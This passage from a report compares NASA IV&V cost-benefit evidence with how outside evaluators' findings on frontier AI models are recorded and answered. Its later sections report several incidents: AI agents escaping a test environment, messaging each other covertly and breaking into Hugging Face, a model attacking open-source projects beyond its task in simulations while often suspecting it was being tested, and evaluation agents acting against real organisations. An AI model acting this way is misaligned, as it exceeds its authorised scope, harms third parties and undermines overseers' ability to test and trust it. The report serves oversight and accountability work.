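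The two missions that Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues studied don't clearly reach even the lower threshold. The ground mission had about 1.3 IV&V issues per 1,000 lines and the flight mission about 0.4. If IV&V cost 5 percent of development instead of 30, the break-even point would fall to 0.5, which the ground mission would pass and the flight mission would narrowly miss. This comparison is rough, because one issue can cover several defects and Hunt's method gives a fault that could destroy the spacecraft the same value as a minor one.

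NASA reviewed the published estimates in 2008 and found ROI values from 1.5 to 12, according to Hunt. The review team could not identify a common method of calculation, and case studies that shared a method still produced different results. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between projects, since IV&V should save more on a project with many early mistakes than on one with few. Without a common method, nobody can separate those project differences from differences in the assumptions. The 83:1 claim, made two years earlier, is about seven times the top of the range.

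Hunt notes that most of the analyses also share NASA's assumption that the defects would have stayed hidden until the software was in use. The positive results of several studies are therefore less reassuring than if each study had tested that assumption separately. Hunt still concludes that IV&V is worth its cost, but he bases this more on safety and functionality than on money.

### A simulated project

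In *Using Software Process Simulation to Assess the Impact of IV&V Activities*, Raffo, Nayak and colleagues instead built a computer model of one NASA software project, with NASA funding. The model has 86 steps, from planning to installation. As simulated documents and code pass through the steps, defects enter and are either repaired or remain. The researchers set the rates at which this happens using NASA data and industry averages. They ran the model without IV&V, then added an IV&V technique at different points and compared the results.

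The first row of the table below is the case without IV&V. In the next four, IV&V uses requirements traceability analysis, which checks that later work products match the requirements. The last row adds model checking, an automated search for states in which the software would break a rule.

| When IV&V takes place | Total effort (person-months) | Change in effort | Defects left in the software | Change in defects left |
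|---|---|---|---|---|
| No IV&V | 346.3 | – | 629 | – |
| Validation, near the end | 355.4 | +2.6% | 574 | −8.8% |
| Coding | 334.1 | −3.5% | 573 | −8.9% |
| Design | 327.9 | −5.3% | 581 | −7.7% |
| Requirements | 326.8 | −5.6% | 600 | −4.7% |
| Requirements, with model checking at coding | 316.2 | −8.7% | 548 | −13.0% |

Late IV&V made the project more expensive because it uncovered extra defects when they were costly to repair. Early IV&V reduced total effort but left more defects in the software, since many had not yet arisen when the analysts looked. A manager who judged IV&V only by development cost would do all of it during requirements and miss defects that a check during coding could have caught. Combining the two techniques at different phases saved the most effort.

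These savings may not account for the effort spent on IV&V, however. The researchers report rework separately from total effort, and subtracting it leaves 144.6 person-months for every version of the project, with or without IV&V. The analysts' time must therefore be either counted as rework or missing from the total. If it is missing, IV&V during requirements saves 19.4 person-months before the analysts' time is subtracted. At 5 percent of the original effort, their work would take 17.3 person-months, and at 10 percent it would take more than IV&V saved. A single technique should take less effort than a full IV&V program, so it could still produce a net saving.

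The model also stops at delivery, so it omits the effort of dealing with the remaining defects in flight. This understates the value of late IV&V in particular. Checking at validation added 9.1 person-months but removed 55 more defects. If the total includes the analysts' time, the extra effort was worthwhile provided each of those defects would have taken more than about three and a half working days to deal with after launch.

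Raffo and colleagues called their results preliminary. The simulation is most useful for comparing different times to do IV&V, because every version of the project starts with the same assumptions. The size of the savings depends on those assumptions, which the simulation cannot confirm.

### What the money leaves out

All of these calculations treat a late defect as an expensive repair, but a defect in flight may destroy the spacecraft before anyone can fix it. In the version of FSW-412 with eight hours between contacts, the battery runs down and the mission ends. Multiplying the cost of a small document change by an escalation factor of 200 would give far less than the price of the spacecraft.

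Bill Jackson, then the IV&V center's acting director, gave SpaceNews a count that comes closer to measuring this kind of benefit. He said that in six years its engineers had caught 248 software flaws that could have led to the loss of a mission and possibly lives. The count does not show how likely each flaw was to cause a loss, or whether the project would have found it anyway.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the probabilities matter. It assumes that each flaw threatened a $500 million mission and that IV&V cost $19 million a year, or $114 million over the six years. If each flaw had a 1-in-1,000 chance of going unnoticed by the project and then destroying the mission, catching all 248 would prevent an expected loss of $124 million, and IV&V would roughly break even. The benefit would be $1.24 billion at 1 in 100 and about $12 million at 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate such small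 probabilities precisely, so including mission losses makes the ROI more relevant to NASA's decision but also less certain.

Lives are even harder to include, because the result would depend on the dollar value NASA assigned to a crew member's life. Neal and colleagues consider it unacceptable to find an error during operation when lives are at stake, whatever the repair would cost. Under that view, managers would choose IV&V for crewed missions on safety grounds even if its financial return were negative.

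Money-based figures can also leave out the cost of the time project engineers spend investigating issues, including issues that IV&V later withdraws, because that cost appears in the project's budget instead of the IV&V Program's. A fair calculation would add it to the cost of IV&V.

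## Evidence on early detection and the cost of late fixes

Every ROI figure for IV&V assumes that a defect costs far more to fix late than early, and that without IV&V the project would have found it late or not at all. The evidence for a steep rise in cost is mostly old and hard to check, and a large modern study found no such rise. Few researchers have tested what a project would have found without IV&V.

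### Where the escalation factors came from

Most escalation factors trace back to *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues followed the citations and found that nearly all ended at this book or Boehm's related papers. Four popular works, with more than 14,500 citations between them, took their evidence from the book.

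Boehm's curve combined figures from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. The underlying data points are unpublished, so nobody can re-analyse them. For TRW and GTE, it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

The IBM source, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), describes formal inspections, in which a small team reads through a design or program to find errors. Fagan writes that fixing errors at this stage is 10 to 100 times cheaper than in the last half of the process, counting programmers' time but not computer time. He doesn't break down repair costs by phase to support that range.

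Fagan measured the time inspections saved on one part of an operating system. Inspecting the design saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines of code, and inspecting the new code saved 51. A third inspection, after unit testing, took 20 hours more than it saved. These figures cover only the coding stage. Fagan believed later stages had also benefited but did not measure this directly, and he warned that IBM's results could not represent every situation.

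Boehm later qualified his figure. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and said they had added "often" deliberately. They put the factor nearer 5 for small, noncritical systems, and noted that good architecture can reduce it even in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

A 2004 report by Stecklein and colleagues on repair costs in five NASA projects listed nine sets of escalation factors from earlier work. According to Menzies and colleagues, only Boehm's set came from real project data. Most of the others were invented examples or had no traceable source, including one that gave a factor of 1,000 for testing. The five NASA projects produced a curve that matched Boehm's, which is better evidence than the list.

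In *Cost Analysis of Requirements, Design, and Code Reviews*, Huston (2008) assumes that a defect takes 4 hours to correct in requirements, 8 in design, 16 in coding and 32 after deployment. His model therefore cannot test whether later fixes take longer. He admits that the hours are arbitrary but cites Fagan for the ratio, although Fagan does not report a doubling at each phase.

### A test on 171 projects

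Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 for the increase, using a database with about 47,000 defect records. The projects included banking systems, medical devices and aviation software, and most were small. The median team had six or seven people, and the paper gives the median duration as 46 days in one place and 61 in another.

All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time, review their own work and inspect each other's. The researchers estimated the time per defect by dividing the total time people spent on a review, inspection or test by the number of defects it removed. For example, if three people each spend 30 minutes in a design review and remove nine defects, each defect takes 10 minutes.

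The table compares their results for requirements defects with two older sets of factors that Neal and colleagues quote in their Space Shuttle case study. In each column, the cost or time in the requirements phase is set to 1.

| Phase of the fix | Boehm | Wolverton (1980) | Menzies and colleagues, median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 5 to 10 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
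| Coding and unit test | 20 | 5 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Integration and system test | 40 | 36 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Operation | 100 | – | – |

The median requirements defect took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 33 minutes in integration testing. Even this increase was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The researchers reported no evidence of the steep rise that most engineers expect.

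The study is strong evidence against a 40-fold increase before delivery on projects like these, but much weaker evidence against a twofold or threefold one. Fix times for requirements defects found in system testing varied so widely that a real increase of that size would be hard to detect. The slowest tenth of those defects took at least 126 minutes each, compared with 42 minutes for those found in a requirements review. Medians are also a poor guide to total repair time if a few repairs account for most of it.

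The measure includes the time spent looking for defects, which can obscure an increase in repair time. If finding a defect takes 9 minutes in every phase, and repairing it takes 1 minute in an early phase and 5 minutes in a late one, the recorded time rises from 10 minutes to 14, a factor of 1.4, although the repair takes five times as long. The ROI formula requires the cost of the repair alone.

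Two of the researchers also worked for the institute that developed the Team Software Process, as the paper discloses. The process's early reviews may have prevented the increase the researchers were looking for, so the result may not hold for teams that work differently.

There is little newer evidence. Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), a blog analysis, mentions only two known datasets, one of which contains counts but no repair times. The analysis uses 7,000 defects from the other, all reported in one safety-critical project. The time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery, so a defect found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found a single phase later. The analysis simplifies by treating all neighbouring phases as equally far apart,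 but the modest increase is consistent with the results from the 171 projects.

### Why defects found late may be harder to fix

Defects found late may be of a different kind from those found early, so comparing average costs by phase does not show how delay affects the cost of fixing a particular defect. For example, a reviewer can spot a missing unit on the page, but a timing fault between two programs may appear only when both are running, and it would be hard to fix whenever it was found.

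Suppose a program has 80 easy defects that always take an hour to fix and 20 hard ones that always take 10 hours. Reviews find 75 easy and 5 hard defects, and testing finds the rest.

| | Easy defects | Hard defects | Total hours | Average hours per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in review | 75 | 5 | 125 | 1.6 |
| Found in testing | 5 | 15 | 155 | 7.8 |

The average effort per fix rises fivefold, even though delay has not made any defect harder to fix. Finding the easy defects earlier would therefore save no time, but a manager who applied that factor to them would expect to save nearly four extra hours on each.

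Selection can also hide a real increase in the cost of late fixes. If a late repair is too expensive, the project may choose a workaround instead, and the repair is left out of the average cost. On a spacecraft, the late defects that are most expensive to repair are especially likely to be excluded this way.

Menzies and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing defects introduced in the same phase, but a design phase can produce both trivial and difficult mistakes. A better test would take a set of known defects, fix a random half immediately and leave the rest until later. Few flight projects would agree to that, but a training project could do it safely.

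### How far this applies to spacecraft

The data from the 171 projects are little evidence about repairs after launch, because they stop at delivery, or about development that takes years. The person who wrote a requirement can probably still remember the reason for it on a two-month project, but may have left a spacecraft project before anyone tests the software. A spacecraft repair may also need new approvals and simulator runs.

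Evidence from larger or safety-critical systems is mixed. At workshops reviewed by Menzies and colleagues, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that repairs after delivery on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early repairs, but they gave no supporting data. By contrast, some classes of non-critical defects at NASA's Johnson Space Center took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. On a missile-defence system with a million lines of code, repair costs rose only slowly during coding and testing.

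Boehm attributed that slow rise to the developers' early work on the riskiest parts of the architecture. If he was right, early checking can flatten the curve, and a manager who cancelled the early checks because the curve was flat might make late repairs expensive again. This is a serious objection to using the flat curve as an argument against IV&V. It does not justify the published ROI figures, though, because they use multipliers that would not apply to such a project.

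After launch, the cost of a fix depends on whether the spacecraft survives and can accept new software. Ground controllers could send a correction to the relay satellite TDRS-K, but in the eight-hour version of FSW-412, the spacecraft would no longer be working and could not be corrected.

Delaying a fix can also be cheaper. Shuttle managers often left minor defects alone until they had another reason to change the same module, because each change risked new errors and required extensive testing. By combining a minor fix with other work, the project could do some of the testing once instead of twice. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, found that serious and moderate IV&V issues stayed open for 284 days on average, and one for 3,049 days.

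### Would the project have found the problem anyway?

Developers find most defects without IV&V. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews catch a median of about 60 percent of defects, with results ranging from 31 to 93 percent across studies. In an insurance program described by Fagan, the developers' inspections found 82 percent of the known errors and unit testing found the rest. No more errors appeared in acceptance testing or the first six months of use. That program had fewer than 4,500 statements, so spacecraft projects will rarely do as well. Still, an ROI calculation that assumes every IV&V issue would otherwise have reached operation leaves out the issues that developers would have found themselves.

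Boehm and Basili raise the same problem with combining several methods: "am I paying for the same defects to be removed three times?" An independent analyst adds most by finding defects that the developers' reviews and tests tend to miss.

Neal and colleagues could not observe this overlap on their Shuttle project because their data left out errors found by the developer. IV&V found only 18 of its 695 errors during integration and system testing. The researchers took this as a sign that few errors remained, but the developer's testers may have found others first.

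In an experiment funded by NASA's Langley Research Center, two groups each built a product from the same requirements, but only one group had an IV&V team (Arthur, Groener and colleagues, 1998, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process*). The group with IV&V detected errors earlier, took significantly less time on average to remove them, and produced a substantially more robust system.

The direction of these results supports IV&V, but comparing only two groups can't establish how large its effect is. If IV&V had no effect, the group using it would still do better by chance half the time. Better results on several measures add little evidence, because a more skilled group would probably find faults sooner, remove them faster and build a sturdier product. Statistical tests on individual faults don't make up for having only two groups, since all the faults in a group come from the same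 people. With five pairs of groups, the chance that the IV&V group would do better in every pair if IV&V had no effect is only 1 in 32.

The IV&V team also added people looking for faults. Unless the other group had equivalent help, the experiment cannot separate the value of independence from the value of extra reviewers. Early discovery may have shortened the average removal time by making repairs easier, or the IV&V team may have lowered the average by finding many faults that were easy to fix.

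### Serious issues on the Space Shuttle

Zelkowitz and Rus studied a real spacecraft program over a much longer period. They examined 777 reports that the Shuttle's IV&V contractor logged between 1988 and mid-1999, along with the developer's defect counts for the primary flight software. Of the 164 reports rated Severity 1 to 3, 80 led to a software change or a proposal for one. The other 84 needed no change, but the developer still had to spend time answering them.

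The researchers could link 51 of the 164 reports to ten software releases. A release here is when the developer handed the software to NASA, often a year before it flew.

| | Before release | After release | Share before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV&V issues, Severity 1 to 3 | 24 | 27 | 47% |
| Defects found by the developer | 886 | 209 | 81% |

The developer found a larger share of its defects early than IV&V did. IV&V issues equaled about 3 percent of the developer's early total but 13 percent of its late total, so IV&V contributed relatively more after release. This does not fit the usual argument for IV&V. The comparison is rough because the IV&V figures also include the backup flight system and issues that proved not to be defects.

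IV&V's late findings are in some ways its most convincing. Of the 80 reports that led to a change or a proposal for one, 33 came after release, including five rated Severity 1. The developer had already finished its main work without resolving those problems, so it is reasonable to assume the developer would have found them late or missed them. The developer still had reviews and tests ahead when the other 47 reports were made, and nobody knows how many of those problems it would have caught.

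NASA, the developer and other groups continued to test the software after release, so even some of the 33 problems found late might have surfaced before flight. Fixing them then would have cost more than during development, but their discovery would not have endangered a crew.

The study reports that nine Severity 1 errors flew on Shuttle missions before IV&V began in 1988 and only one afterward, in code that never ran. Nine of the later releases changed about 404,000 lines in total, compared with a core system of 450,000 lines, so a shortage of new code does not explain the fall.

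Other factors could also explain these results. NASA introduced IV&V after the Challenger accident, when it also had strong reasons to improve the rest of its process, and Zelkowitz and Rus acknowledge that other improvements may have affected error detection. By 1999, there had also been much more time to find errors from the early 1980s than errors in the newest releases. The researchers could not separate these effects from those of IV&V, and they had no Shuttle program without IV&V from the same years for comparison.

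They could not determine how much money IV&V saved either, but their budget figure allows a rough break-even estimate. Shuttle IV&V cost about $3 million to $3.5 million a year in the three years before they wrote. If spending was similar throughout the 11 years, IV&V cost between $400,000 and $500,000 for each of the 80 reports that led to a change or proposal. To break even through cheaper repairs alone, it would have to save about that much per report, less whatever the milder issues saved. Thirteen of the 80 were rated Severity 1 or 2. Dividing the entire cost among those 13 gives up to $3 million each, which is small beside the loss of an orbiter and its crew.

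### Which ROI claims survive

A hypothetical project shows how much the two assumptions matter together. IV&V costs $500,000 and finds 100 requirements issues, which cost $1,000 each to fix immediately. In the first row of the table below, all 100 would otherwise have surfaced in operation. In the other rows, the developers would have caught 60 in design and 36 in integration and system testing, leaving four to surface in operation.

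| Assumptions | Cost of repairs without IV&V | Savings | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues surface in operation, at 100 times the early cost | $10 million | $9.9 million | 18.8 |
| Developers find 96 before launch, with Boehm's factors of 5, 40 and 100 | $2.14 million | $2.04 million | 3.1 |
| Developers find 96 before launch, with factors of 1, 2.5 and 100 | $550,000 | $450,000 | −0.1 |

The factors of 1 and 2.5 in the last row are close to the median results from the 171 projects. Most of the remaining repair cost, $400,000 out of $550,000, comes from the four issues that reach operation. The factor of 100 for those four still comes from Boehm, because the newer data do not cover operation.

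The Langley experiment and the Shuttle records both support the claim that IV&V keeps some serious faults out of flight, and the Shuttle's late findings are hard to dismiss. Neither source gives a reliable estimate of how many faults IV&V would prevent on another mission.

Early repair is probably cheaper too, but for fixes made before launch, the data are better for a factor of 2 or 3 than for a factor of 40. Larger factors may still apply to big, long projects or to mistakes in the basic architecture.

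The evidence does not establish that IV&V saves more on repairs than it costs. Published returns of 1.5 to 12 may be right for some projects, but a manager can't use them to predict the return on the next one without knowing what the developers would have found without IV&V. The 83:1 claim is not a valid estimate of the return, and its arithmetic can't show whether there is a net saving at all. The stronger financial argument is that IV&V prevents lost missions, but neither the Langley experiment nor the Shuttle records show how often it does.

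## How outside evaluators' findings on AI models are handled today

Outside organisations test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and report problems to the companies that build them. These evaluators include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They look for ways that people could misuse a model and for harmful things it might do unprompted. Their work resembles that of NASA's IV&V analysts, except that AI developers usually respond to findings voluntarily, while NASA's rules require projects to respond to IV&V's issues.

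### Who controls access, publication and release

The developer decides what an evaluator can examine. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary and says both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

Limited access weakens outside evaluators' conclusions. Apollo tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for three days before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found little misbehaviour, but Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo judged that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing time. It also could not compare Astra's awareness with that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought,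 the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

The evaluator usually reports to the developer first. Government officials may also receive the findings. The UK government says that AISI's findings inform its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries.

The public mostly learns of evaluators' findings from a system card, the developer's document describing a new model and its tests. The amount of detail varies. Anthropic gave AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs their own sections in the card for Claude Opus 4.6. For two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarised METR's testing in one sentence, describing it as consistent with the company's own assessment of how much the models speed up AI research. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether METR raised any problems during the process.

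The developer also decides on release. OpenAI said in advance that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities, but OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. It then released Astra while AISI was still investigating one of AISI's findings. NASA's IV&V analysts can't stop a launch either, but an official above the project makes that decision.

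### Weaknesses reported in 2025

The fastest documented repair followed CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. In July 2025, CAISI found two vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker control that computer and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought nobody could exploit the vulnerabilities, but then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

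IV&V issues on the Space Shuttle stayed open far longer on average than findings reported to OpenAI. This is weak evidence that OpenAI was more diligent, because it can update a product on its own servers at any time. That ability also gives AI developers fewer good reasons to defer a fix than the Shuttle program had.

OpenAI does not say whether CAISI tested the repair. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the center's work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details.

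AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and involved more checking. From May 2025, AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them in response, and AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some reports led to product changes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to further training of the classifiers that screen for dangerous content.

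OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of change, or whether it rejected any or left any unresolved. It does cite AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger over the collaboration. This is the closest the account comes to an evaluator's sign-off, though it covers the whole system, while a NASA sign-off covers one issue.

Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI successive versions of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes five of their findings. Anthropic patched the weaknesses in the first group. It restructured its safeguards after another finding, to resist a class of attacks and not just the one reported. Two more findings led to better detection or filtering. Anthropic was still using the last one to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

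"Improved" is a less definite outcome than "fixed". A filter that used to miss 80 percent of one kind of attack and now misses 20 percent has improved, but an attacker can still get through by trying several times. An IV&V analyst would want to know the remaining miss rate and who had accepted it.

The companies wrote both of these accounts, and AISI's short post directs readers to them. A developer has good reason to withhold technical details that would help attackers. It also has a reason to choose examples it handled well, so these cases can't show how often developers reject a finding or leave it open.

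### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack.

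METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July and asked for the last question, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat.

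These limits matter in the same way as the scope of an IPEP. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before the agreed period. OpenAI's own technical report covered some of the earlier history, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on it to report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The public therefore learned about OpenAI's most awkward failure from OpenAI, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check its account.

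OpenAI responded well to the investigators' complaints about the evidence. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and reasoned, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their first report, the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, and in their second they pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back after each report and eventually supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

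They then checked whether the new data was good enough by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board. This amounts to closure verification, but only for a problem with the evidence. It did not show whether OpenAI had corrected the models' behaviour.

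Nobody outside OpenAI could have retested that behaviour, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the main model. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it also prevents investigators from checking whether the model would do the same again. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, among other kinds of access.

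OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. In return, METR could state at the top of the published report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to its conclusions. METR wrote that OpenAI had not, except where noted in the text.

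METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. It depends more on being invited back. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from admitting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. NASA's analysts also need a project's goodwill, but the rules guarantee them work on the largest missions even if the last project disliked their findings.

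OpenAI published its report and a statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's report. METR's work had partly informed OpenAI's report, but METR did not see it before publication. A reader who wants OpenAI's answer to a particular METR finding therefore has to compare the two reports. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

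### GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could do no real damage. In 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent).

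In NASA's terms, the clearer instruction is a workaround. It helps a great deal, but every user has to remember to write it, and it does not remove the behaviour completely.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these results in Astra's system card on the day of release. The card also included AISI's main doubt about them. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI did not yet know how much this had influenced the model's actions. The finding is much less worrying if the model attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake. AISI was running further experiments on this.

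However, OpenAI does not say in the section on AISI's findings whether it agrees with them, plans to change the model or accepts the risk. Elsewhere in the card, it describes a system that monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. That system might catch an attack like the ones AISI saw, but OpenAI does not present it as a response to the findings.

The finding has no severity rating either, although OpenAI has a scale that might fit. Its internal monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with 4 the worst, which is the reverse of NASA's order. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. An unauthorised attack on a software project seems to be at least a 3.

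A rating and a reply would also help readers reconcile two results that seem to conflict. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found that Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol, and concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models did.

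Both results could be right, because everyday coding and a hacking exercise that keeps failing put a model under different pressures. Astra may behave better in the first and worse in the second. An IV&V team and a project in this position would be expected to record which result they relied on and why.

The figures are also hard to match. The Next Web's account of the September results gave a rate of 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, while the system card implies 12 percent for Astra. AISI may have changed the test or counted a different set of actions. Because the finding has no identifier, an outsider can't easily tell whether the higher figure updates the earlier one or describes something new. The card's change log has six entries up to 29 September, but none mentions AISI's results.

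### Five questions about each case

The table below shows whether each finding had its own record, a severity rating, a written answer, a retest and a public trace. "Not stated" means the public accounts do not mention it.

| Question | OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 | Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and AISI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does each finding have its own record? | Partly: more than a dozen separate reports from AISI; not stated for CAISI | Not stated | Not stated; METR's report follows seven agreed questions | Not stated |
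| Does it have a severity? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Did the developer answer in writing? | Not stated; OpenAI later summarised its fixes | Not stated; Anthropic later summarised its changes | Partly: OpenAI wrote its own report | Not stated |
| Did the evaluator retest? | Yes for AISI, in repeated rounds; not stated for CAISI | Partly: the institutes tested later versions; not stated for each weakness | No: the main model was unavailable and OpenAI's remedies were out of scope | Not stated; AISI was running further experiments |
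| Is there a public trace? | Yes: a summary by OpenAI | Yes: a summary by Anthropic | Yes: a long report by METR, with redactions | Yes: a summary in the system card and a later AISI post |

Many of the missing records probably exist. A company that triages a dozen vulnerability reports must rank them somehow, and its engineers presumably log the repairs. The table therefore shows what an outsider can check, which may be much less than the developer and the evaluator know.

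The last row gives too favorable a picture because the table includes only cases with a public trace; outsiders could not have studied any others. Findings that a developer received privately and ignored would not appear in the table.

Retesting was most common when the evaluator and the developer worked together for months on safeguards that the developer was still building. The developer wanted to know whether its latest version worked, so another round of tests was useful to both. Retesting was less common after an incident or just before a release, because the evaluator had only days to work and the developer had other priorities.

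The easiest case to trace began with a failure in AISI's own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks, but AISI had given them live internet access and switched off some safety filters to measure their full abilities.

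Because AISI identified 19 separate events, OpenAI could say publicly that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. On 1 October 2026, AISI described the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack. An outsider can follow this problem from discovery to the repairs and the search for a cause. AISI had an advantage over other evaluators, though, because the failed test was its own and it needed no developer's permission to publish.

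### What pledges and laws require

Recent commitments deal mainly with evaluators' access. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match it. Anthropic also plans to have METR independently review incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

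Embedded evaluators would have more time than the six days METR's team spent at OpenAI or the three days Apollo had with Astra. They would probably also see internal records that the public accounts leave out. But a developer can promise evaluators access without promising to respond to their findings, and could still ignore them.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its own controls, so the accord would help get outside evaluators' findings answered mainly if a company's controls required it to answer them.

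California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is similar but binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet this summary requirement by naming the organisations that tested the model, without reporting what it did about their findings. But the law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promised a response to every serious finding within 30 days, breaking that promise could have legal consequences.

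The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in getting findings to someone other than the developer. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when a search finds no suitable evaluator. They must include any available evaluators' reports, subject to confidentiality, in the model report they send to the European Commission's AI Office.

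A regulator with the evaluator's report can ask the developer what it did about a particular finding. The code does not require the developer to reply to the evaluator about each finding or to let the evaluator retest a fix.

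## Which NASA practices could transfer to AI evaluation

AI evaluators could adopt most of NASA's record-keeping with small changes. Closure verification needs the most redesign, because a model that misbehaves only occasionally can pass a few tests without having been fixed. Evaluators can't require developers to respond to issues on their own, because that duty depends on a rule or contract that binds the developer.

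Researchers have already proposed several of these practices for AI. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adapts IV&V to software written by AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies and that developers publish their responses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard form for reporting flaws. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes an audit with deadlines, appeals and a check on each remedy.

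### How an AI model differs from flight software

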